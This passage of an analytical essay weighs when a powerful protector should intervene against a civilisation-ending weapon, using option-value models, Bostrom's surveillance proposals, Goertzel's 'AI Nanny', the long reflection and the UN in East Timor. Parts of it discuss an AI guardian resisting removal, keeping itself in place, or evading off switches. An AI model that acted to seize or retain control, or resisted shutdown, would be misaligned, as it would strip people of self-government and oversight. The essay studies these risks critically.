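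In the last row, greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive, even though the possible damage is worse. If the damage turns out to be high, society will have the policy in place from year ten whether or not it waited, so the severity of that outcome doesn't affect the timing. The timing depends on how much society would regret the policy if the damage turned out to be low. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

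For a protector, the sunk cost corresponds to lock-in, and the pollution corresponds to the danger it wants to remove. The recoverable policy corresponds to a rescue that the inhabitants could largely undo, which is a reason to look for ways to make interventions recoverable. But waiting costs the society in Pindyck's model only money, whereas a protector that waits could let the civilisation be destroyed.

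### A protector that waits

The figures from the earlier comparison of extinction with lock-in can illustrate the effect of this difference. In that comparison, the chance of extinction without intervention (p) was 0.2, the chance that intervention causes lock-in (q) was 0.3, and a locked-in future was worth half as much as an open one (L = 0.5). Intervening at once scored 0.85 and never intervening scored 0.80.

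Suppose now that p is the probability that the danger is real, meaning that it will destroy the civilisation sooner or later unless the protector intervenes. Waiting will reveal whether it is real, but there is a chance w that a real danger strikes first. If the danger turns out not to be real, the protector stays out and the civilisation keeps its open future. If it is real and has not yet struck, the protector intervenes, for a score of 0.85. So

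value of waiting = (1 − p) + p(1 − w) × 0.85

If w is 0.25, waiting scores 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.9275, clearly better than acting now.

This follows from Pindyck's two quantities. The opportunity cost of acting now is 0.12, because acting imposes an expected loss of 0.15 in the 80 per cent of cases with no real danger. Its opportunity benefit is only 0.0425, which comes from the 5 per cent of cases in which a real danger would have struck during the wait. Acting now is better only if w is above about 0.71.

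This threshold depends heavily on how likely the danger is to be real:

| Probability that the danger is real (p) | Acting now is better if w is above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never better |
| 0.2 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 |

In the running example, the instructions for the weapon are already public and a thousand people want to use it, so p is close to 1. Waiting to find out whether the danger is real would be a mistake unless the risk of delay was tiny. The protector might still learn something else, such as whether destroying one ingredient would be enough, but would have to do so quickly.

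The threshold also limits how long a protector should wait. If a real danger has a 5 per cent chance of striking each year, w is about 0.40 after ten years and passes 0.71 after about 24. With p at 0.2, a protector should wait if it expects an answer in ten years, but act now if it expects one in thirty.

A protector that rushes in after an alarm might be much more likely to cause lock-in than one with time to plan, but this matters little in this example. Even if a late rescue were certain to cause lock-in, waiting would score 0.875, because most of its advantage comes from leaving alone the civilisations that were never in danger.

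False alarms matter more. Suppose that waiting always reveals a real danger but sometimes raises a false alarm about a safe civilisation, and that the protector intervenes after every alarm. Waiting remains better than acting now until about 65 per cent of safe civilisations set off an alarm. If they all do, the protector learns nothing, and waiting scores about 0.81. This agrees with Fisher's point that waiting has option value only for someone who learns from it.

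### Too little warning

The example assumes that the protector can intervene as soon as it learns that the danger is real. Bostrom doubts that anyone could count on this. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing a result and a blogger posting, the following week, a way for anybody to use it to cause mass destruction. With so little warning, the means of stopping people would have to exist already.

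He also points out that governments have been slow even when the danger was obvious. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that a crisis or an accident could lead to nuclear annihilation. They could have reduced the risk substantially by scrapping most of their weapons, which might also have saved more than ten trillion dollars, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Someone has to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections and negotiate terms. A single reluctant country can hold up the rest for years, and by the time it agrees, another may have changed its mind.

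Bostrom adds that the time available could be negative, meaning the measures must be in place before everyone can see the need for them. This could happen if people can still deny the danger despite the evidence, or if officials cannot explain it without teaching people how to cause it.

A protector with no equals does not need a treaty, so the slowness of diplomacy is a weaker objection. But even if it could defeat any army, it would still need a network of inspectors and a way to recognise a half-built device. If these take longer to build than the warning allows, a protector that waits unprepared cannot intervene at all. Its score falls to 0.80, the same as for never intervening, and acting now becomes the better choice.

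The protector could instead build the means now and leave them unused until it knows more. This option has a cost too, because, as Bostrom acknowledges, a surveillance system on standby makes oppression more likely. Let s be the chance that the standby system itself leads to lock-in, and assume that if it does, it also removes the danger. With w at 0.25, preparing and waiting scores

0.9275(1 − s) + 0.5s

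Preparing while waiting is better than acting now if s is below about 0.18, and better than waiting unprepared if s is below about 0.30. Bostrom's objection is therefore a strong argument for preparing early if the preparations are unlikely to entrench anyone. It is an argument for immediate guardianship only if the protector cannot prepare safely.

Some preparations carry less risk of lock-in than others. A sensor that detected only the weapon would give the protector earlier warning but little information about anyone's politics. If it cut w from 0.25 to 0.125, waiting would score about 0.95.

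### Precaution against both losses

Sunstein likens early measures of this kind to buying an option, such as land that has gold under it when mining would cost more than the gold is worth. The buyer may never dig, but can if the cost falls. A precaution that requires effort or inconvenience rather than money can also preserve flexibility.

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) applies option value to public policy through the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or how likely it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. People who worry about irreversible harm tend to favour "act, then learn" over "wait and learn". Some people took the "wait and learn" view of climate change, thinking that governments should do more research before spending heavily on cutting emissions. Sunstein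 replies that the results of waiting might be irreversible, or at best difficult and expensive to reverse.

Under a similar principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A protector could use this principle to justify taking over before it has proof that the weapon works, but the inhabitants could just as easily use it to justify resisting before they have proof that the protector means to stay.

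Sunstein warns that irreversible harms are "sometimes on all sides of social problems", and that regulation itself may cause them. In the same article he proposes a second principle, for catastrophes, which recommends special precautions against the worst case. He warns that here too, removing the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

Precaution can still be useful despite these warnings, but the protector has to weigh what each precaution would preserve against what it would put at risk. A sensor preserves the choice between intervening and staying out. Guardianship preserves the civilisation's existence but may end its ability to choose how it lives, so calling it insurance leaves out much of what the civilisation could lose. Staying out without watching has no downside at first and preserves self-government, but only for as long as the civilisation survives.

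### How a rescue differs from a pollution policy

In Pindyck's model, society survives long enough to learn how high the damage is. If it waits and the damage turns out to be high, it has lost money but can still adopt the policy. A civilisation that goes extinct while waiting cannot, so his good news principle does not carry over to extinction. The possibility of extinction before the uncertainty is resolved makes the worst outcome relevant to when to act.

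Extinction also ends the learning that makes the inhabitants' options valuable. Under a guardian that allowed research and open debate, people might still discover a better way to live and perhaps persuade the guardian to permit it. Even someone who cares only about option value therefore has a reason to treat extinction as worse than lock-in.

But a locked-in society may stop producing the evidence that would show the intervention was a mistake. In Pindyck's example, recovering 90 per cent of the policy's cost helps the society only because it finds out in year ten whether the policy was necessary. If a guardian never lets the inhabitants govern themselves, nobody will find out how well they would do it, so a right to reverse the intervention would be of little use to them.

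Intervention can also produce knowledge. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the 1974 article by Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land, which they call "independent learning". But what a protector learns may depend on what it does. Inspectors who search workshops might discover within a month how many people are building devices, which distant observation might not reveal in ten years. A short, limited intervention could then be the best way to find out whether a longer one was necessary. It would not reveal how the inhabitants would have handled the weapon without intervention.

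In the simplest models, the same party learns, decides and lives with the result. Sunstein likewise writes of regulators paying to maintain "their own flexibility". A protector that waits can still choose whether to intervene, but the inhabitants risk dying in the meantime. The option value that matters is the inhabitants', and it depends on whether they can get the evidence and act on it. A protector that shared whatever it safely could would give them a chance to control the weapon themselves.

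The model's discounting of costs is also a poor fit for lock-in. Of the 1.330 billion dollars that society could save by waiting, 1 billion comes from the even chance that it will never need the policy. The other 0.330 billion comes from paying later, since money spent in ten years counts for a third less. Without that part, acting now would be the better choice under the original assumptions. Discounting makes sense for money because society can invest the 2 billion dollars in the meantime. People can't invest self-government in the same way, and those who lose it in ten years do not lose a third less than those who lose it today.

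Discounted at 4 per cent a year, a loss a century away counts for less than a fiftieth of the same loss today, and the freedom of a billion people a thousand years from now counts for less than a hundred-millionth of one living person's. A protector that used this rate could ignore almost all of what permanent guardianship takes away, and almost all of what extinction takes away beyond the deaths of people now alive. The waiting example avoids this problem because it has no discount rate, but its result still depends on how much a locked-in future is worth. If L were 0.9 instead of 0.5, acting now would be the better choice whenever w was above about 0.12.

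## Limited, temporary and self-ending rescue

Defenders of intervention often reply to the worry about lock-in that a protector can avert the catastrophe without making anything else permanent. The protector could address only one danger, set a date for leaving, share control with others, or leave the large questions until people can discuss them safely. Pindyck's finding that recoverable costs favour acting early gives a protector a reason to prefer a rescue that the inhabitants could largely undo.

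### Narrow scope

A protector with a narrow task leaves taxes, borders and schools to the inhabitants, who can go on changing them. The case for prevention supports only such narrow powers. Bostrom wants a global authority that can settle disputes that might otherwise end in devastation, but his argument doesn't require it to make states cooperate on anything else. He also suggests starting with particular technologies. For instance, a few companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a DNA synthesis machine. Inspectors would then closely monitor only those companies.

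This works only if a weapon depends on something that few people supply. Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may not work for long. In the running example, the parts are cheap and common. Unless the protector finds an essential ingredient, it has to watch people, and some of them will resent being watched.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that this resentment could increase the danger. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the people who would destroy civilisation, and he warns that expanded surveillance, even if well-intentioned, could radicalise more of them. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A fictional example is not evidence of how common such radicalisation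 is, and a restrained inspectorate might provoke much less hatred than the Cultural Revolution did.

But even a modest effect could matter. Suppose a thousand people want to use the weapon and inspectors catch 99 per cent of them, so ten get through. If resentment raises the thousand to two thousand, twenty get through, and the inspectors must catch 99.5 per cent to bring the number back to ten. That probably requires more intrusive searches, which may cause more resentment.

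Ćirković would rather map possible technologies to find the dangerous ones before anyone invents them, and work to deradicalise people. A map might have helped this civilisation before the discovery, but the instructions are already public.

### A fixed end date

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes an AI protector that is meant to be temporary. He expects technology to let small groups do more and more damage with ever less money and skill, and he thinks nobody knows how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably do good. He therefore considers a more modest machine, perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would keep people safe while they worked out what to build next.

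The machine would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, which include:

- ceding control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity
- preventing technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals
- avoiding actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew in advance
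- staying open to suggestions from thoughtful humans that it is misreading its goals

An end date limits how long any mistake can last and gives people a date to prepare for. Until then, however, this machine is a guardian with a task far wider than policing weapons. It then hands power to another machine, so people will govern themselves only if they have designed a successor that lets them. It might also treat any means of removing it early as a threat to its other goals. The goal about majorities restrains its actions but does not clearly require it to leave when a majority asks.

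Goertzel calls the idea "odious" but possibly necessary, and he acknowledges what could go wrong. If people solved the hard problems after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. If they had not solved them after 200, they could launch the machine again. If someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the start, nobody could undo the mistake, and his only reply is "Oops." He admits that the builders might secretly program the machine to obey only them. He thinks an open, international project would make this less likely. He also thinks the risk that suspicious rivals would torture them for the password would deter the builders, but it would not deter builders who already commanded the robots.

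The LessWrong entry *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggest that making such a machine safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a far more powerful AI safe. Goertzel thinks his machine would be much easier to make safe, because it would not have to keep its goals stable while radically redesigning itself. He is probably right that this removes one hard problem, but the machine would still have to interpret words like "threaten" and "oppose" correctly for two centuries.

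A relaunch could turn a temporary guardian into a very long-lasting one. If each term of 200 years has an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, the average stay is 1,000 years. In a later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel also considers a version designed to hold back superhuman AI forever.

A fixed end date also does not depend on whether the danger has passed. Six months was long enough for many of the wars that Roman dictators fought, but a public recipe for a weapon does not expire. A *reauthorisation clause* is more flexible because it lets people vote to renew an arrangement that would otherwise lapse on a set date. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends such clauses for major international laws and treaties, particularly on the rights of digital beings and on resources in space. MacAskill and Assadi also suggest an explicitly temporary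 ban on settling space or acquiring resources there, so that nobody permanently divides up those resources before people have thought about how to do it.

Renewal can become a habit. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, yet presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. The president both holds the emergency powers and decides whether to keep them. In the running example, the states could vote on renewal instead, but they would depend on the protector for much of the evidence. A unanimity rule would also let a single state end the inspections while a thousand people still wanted to use the weapon.

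### Divided control

Bostrom proposes a surveillance system with *structured transparency*, in which several independent parties must give permission before the system can operate. Each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and faces removed where possible. An inspector might learn that someone in a building had assembled half a device, but nothing about the neighbours' politics. The system would still exist, but the inhabitants could keep control over its uses.

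Choosing how many permissions to require involves a trade-off, which some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose five bodies hold keys to the system, and catching each of the thousand would-be bombers takes one search. Each body decides independently, with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a justified search and a 20 per cent chance of going along with an abuse.

| Keys needed | Would-be bombers missed | Chance that an abuse goes ahead |
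|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 226 | 0.03% |
| 4 of 5 | 23 | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 6% |

Requiring every key makes abuse very unlikely, but more than two hundred cities could burn. If three keys are required, almost nobody gets through, but about one attempted abuse in seventeen succeeds.

The assumption that the five bodies would act independently is optimistic. After the first city burned, all five might panic together, and over several decades one faction could gain control of most of them. A protector with enough soldiers could also threaten the people who hold the keys, or build a second system that the keys don't control. Bostrom claims only that good design might make surveillance "somewhat resistant" to misuse.

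### Leaving the large questions for later

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), AI safety researcher Nate Soares writes that he expects some small group will have to prevent an AI catastrophe, because no competent worldwide collaboration exists to do it. He agrees with critics that so few people should not decide everyone's fate, but thinks the group can act without doing so. He proposes that the group first end the acute danger, make no lasting decisions while it is in a hurry, and then hand the question of the future to some process that leaves room for moral growth. He thinks it would be a tragedy for any present society to lock in its values, as it would have been if the Romans had locked in theirs.

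He gives several reasons for optimism. Once nobody can destroy the world tomorrow, people can take as long as they need. The researchers he knows already want to avoid imposing their own views. He also thinks that anyone able to end the danger safely must be unusually competent and sane, and that such people are more likely to want to give up the power. This last reason is the weakest, because Augustus was extremely competent and kept power until he died. The modesty of researchers who have no such power is also poor evidence about whoever eventually gets it.

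The *long reflection* is a more ambitious plan of the same kind. Humanity would first make itself safe, then spend a long period working out what is valuable, and only afterwards take irreversible steps such as spreading to the stars. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, credits MacAskill and Ord with popularising the idea. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes supporters' proposals for its length, which range from centuries to millions of years.

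According to *Long reflection*, an entry on the EA Forum, critics including Stocker and Hanson argue that removing nearly all existential risk would itself require the large, irreversible decisions that people were supposed to postpone, such as those about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds.

Whether this objection defeats Soares's plan depends on the danger. In the running example, if destroying a scarce ingredient ends the threat, the protector can do that and leave every other question open. If the weapon needs no scarce ingredient, the acute danger may never end. The inhabitants would then have to either hold their discussion while inspectors watch or postpone it indefinitely.

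Hanson also objects that many people's small choices tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades add up to changes that a society could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing such changes for centuries, he argues, would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. People would also grow used to a static world and come to think it ideal. The reflection might go on forever if a small group could veto any proposal to end it.

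Almost any change short of extinction could be reversed with unlimited effort and resources. A defender who would delay only strictly irreversible changes, and let those that are merely hard to reverse go ahead, therefore has to say how hard a change must be to reverse before it counts as irreversible, and someone has to enforce that limit.

*The Long (Self-)Correction*, a forum post, questions whether lack of time is people's main problem. If human judgement is unsafe, a thousand years of reflection might make people more confident in their mistakes.

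Hanson returned to the subject in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's *What We Owe The Future*. He distinguishes two ways values could stop changing. One immortal power could take over and impose its own values, or competition among many groups could spread the fittest values everywhere. MacAskill wants to restrain competition, for instance through norms that stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. Hanson answers that any central power strong enough to do this, or to maintain a long reflection, might freeze values itself, and he guesses it would do so much faster than competition would.

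Hanson offers no estimate to support that guess, and another part of his review partly counts against it. He doubts that immortality makes values stable, because firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change what they want. If he is right, the values of the officials in charge of a long reflection would also drift, which makes a permanent freeze less likely but also makes their promise to step down less reliable.

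### Who could make the protector leave

All these designs need someone to enforce them, and this is hard to arrange for a protector without equals:

1. A rule that requires the protector to leave binds it against its will only if someone can make it leave.
2. Whoever can make it leave must be able to defeat it, whether by force or by withholding something it needs.
3. Nobody can defeat an all-powerful protector.
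4. So no such rule can bind an all-powerful protector against its will.

Adding a stronger enforcer does not help, because the enforcer would then be the all-powerful party, and someone would have to be able to make *it* leave.

The argument does not rule out that the protector might leave willingly. Goertzel relies on this possibility when he makes leaving one of the machine's own goals, so the end date is only as reliable as the builders' control over those goals.

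An off switch would let a weak party defeat a strong one, so a protector with a working switch is not all-powerful in the relevant sense. But the protector would have to leave the switch intact even when it was sure that using the switch would be a disaster. Anyone who stole the switch could also end the inspections.

A protector could also be weaker from the start, since stopping a thousand scattered plotters takes less force than defeating every state at once. Suppose the civilisation has ten equally strong states, and the protector could defeat any three of them together but not seven. It could then overpower a single state that sheltered bomb-makers, but seven states could enforce a renewal vote by expelling it. They might expel it by mistake, or each might hold back in the hope that the others would do the fighting. A protector already stronger than all ten would have to destroy some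 of its weapons or arm the states before they could enforce a vote, and it may think that too dangerous.

### East Timor, 1999 to 2002

The United Nations once governed all of East Timor and then left. Indonesia had invaded the territory in 1975. In August 1999, 78.5 per cent of voters in a UN-run ballot rejected autonomy within Indonesia and so chose independence. Militias backed by the Indonesian army then killed more than a thousand people and destroyed most of the territory's buildings. An Australian-led force restored order, and in October the Security Council set up a transitional UN administration.

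The UN administration was a guardianship with a broad scope. It held all legislative and executive power and ran the courts, and its head, Sérgio Vieira de Mello, could make law by signing a regulation. Jarat Chopra, an official who resigned from the mission in 2000, compared the UN's legal position to that of a pre-constitutional monarch.

The UN's mandate in East Timor originally ran to the end of January 2001, and the Security Council extended it twice. Voters elected an assembly in August 2001, the assembly adopted a constitution the following March, and East Timor became independent on 20 May 2002. The UN overran its first deadline by almost 16 months, but it did hand over power.

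Several outside checks made this possible. The mandate would lapse unless the Security Council renewed it, and any of the five permanent members could veto a renewal. The mission had no army or tax revenue of its own, and the governments that lent it soldiers and paid its bills did not want to do so indefinitely. Inside the country, an organised independence movement under Xanana Gusmão pressed for a faster transfer, and from 2000 East Timorese ministers shared a cabinet with UN officials. Voters had already chosen independence, so the UN only had to decide when it would happen.

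Kosovo shows how much it can matter whether a mandate continues or expires by default. In June 1999 the Security Council put Kosovo under UN administration until the Council decides otherwise. A veto of a resolution to end the mission therefore keeps it in place, whereas in East Timor a veto of renewal would have ended the mission. Twenty-five years later the Kosovo mission still existed, although it had lost most of its powers. The mandate's wording is only part of the explanation, because Indonesia accepted East Timor's independence and Serbia has not accepted Kosovo's.

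The UN may also have left East Timor too soon. In 2006 its soldiers and police fought each other, and about 150,000 people fled their homes. The government asked for help, foreign troops returned, and a new UN mission stayed until the end of 2012. In the running example, if the protector left too early, there might be nobody left to ask it to return.

That protector also would not face the checks that worked on the UN, because it has no council above it and does not need to borrow soldiers. East Timor is good evidence that a guardian will leave if it depends on others who want it to, as the weaker protector among the ten states would, but it is little evidence of what a guardian that depends on nobody would do.

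### The lock-in paradox

Even if the protector leaves on time, somebody else might make their own power permanent afterwards. MacAskill calls the resulting difficulty the *lock-in paradox*. In a passage that Hanson quotes, he writes that "we need to lock-in some institutions and ideas" to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. The reasoning can be put as follows:

1. A future stays open only if no group can end everyone else's power to change things.
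2. Some groups will try to, and if nothing restrains them, the strongest may succeed.
3. A rule against this is little use if such a group can repeal it as soon as it wins a vote.
4. So the rule must be harder to change than ordinary laws.
5. So keeping most things open requires making some things hard to change.

The protection has to cover the amendment procedure too. If a ban on dictatorship takes a three-quarters majority to repeal, but a simple majority can change that requirement, a would-be dictator needs only two simple majorities.

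The paradox is milder than it sounds, because "hard to change" need not mean impossible to change. West Germany's Basic Law of 1949, written under Allied occupation, is better designed than the unamendable articles of Cyprus's constitution. Most of it can be changed by ordinary amendment. Amendments may not abolish certain principles, such as human dignity and democracy, but the last article lets the German people replace the whole text, including those principles, with a constitution they freely adopt.

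### What to fix, and whose values it settles

A protector needs rules that provide enough protection while closing off the fewest choices. A Happier World, a group that makes videos about MacAskill's book, suggests locking in values such as reason, reflection and empathy, a paradox it says it is "happy to live with". MacAskill would prefer to remove the risk of lock-in entirely, partly because people would then have no reason to race to impose their values first. If some lock-in is coming anyway, he favours values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory".

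In *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, Schliesser (2023) objects that MacAskill presumes to legislate for humanity without its consent. He thinks taking moral disagreement seriously means tolerating people who are closed-minded and dislike moral risk. He draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who holds that people's basic interest is in not being forced to act against their conscience, and that this matters more than being able to choose their own ends. That view would give priority to the freedom to stay out of other people's experiments, while MacAskill's approach would give more weight to free speech and debate. A strict religious community might welcome Kukathas's protection and regard MacAskill's as an attack.

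The forum post *Questions about value lock-in, paternalism, and empowerment* gives a general reason to expect such disputes. Anyone trying to preserve people's meaningful choices has to judge which choices are meaningful. Even keeping every question open involves a judgment, because it rejects the view that some questions are already settled.

A protector can still overrule fewer people by making only procedures permanent, not values. Requiring everyone to be open-minded would condemn the strict community's whole way of life, whereas a rule that nobody may stop others from voting, leaving or criticising their rulers would let its members believe and teach what they like. They might still object that their children could leave, so even this rule is not neutral, but it settles far fewer disputed questions.

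In the running example, the protector might make three things hard to change: the ban on the weapon, a vote every ten years on whether inspections continue, and the right to argue for ending them. Almost everyone already wants the ban. The vote and the right to argue would be more contentious, because people who want permanent inspections would have to keep winning the argument for them. But if the protector made only the ban hard to change, it could decide by itself how long to stay. With all three rules in place, the inhabitants could change everything else by ordinary means and could lawfully send the inspectors away. If the protector refused to leave, they would still need enough power to force it out.
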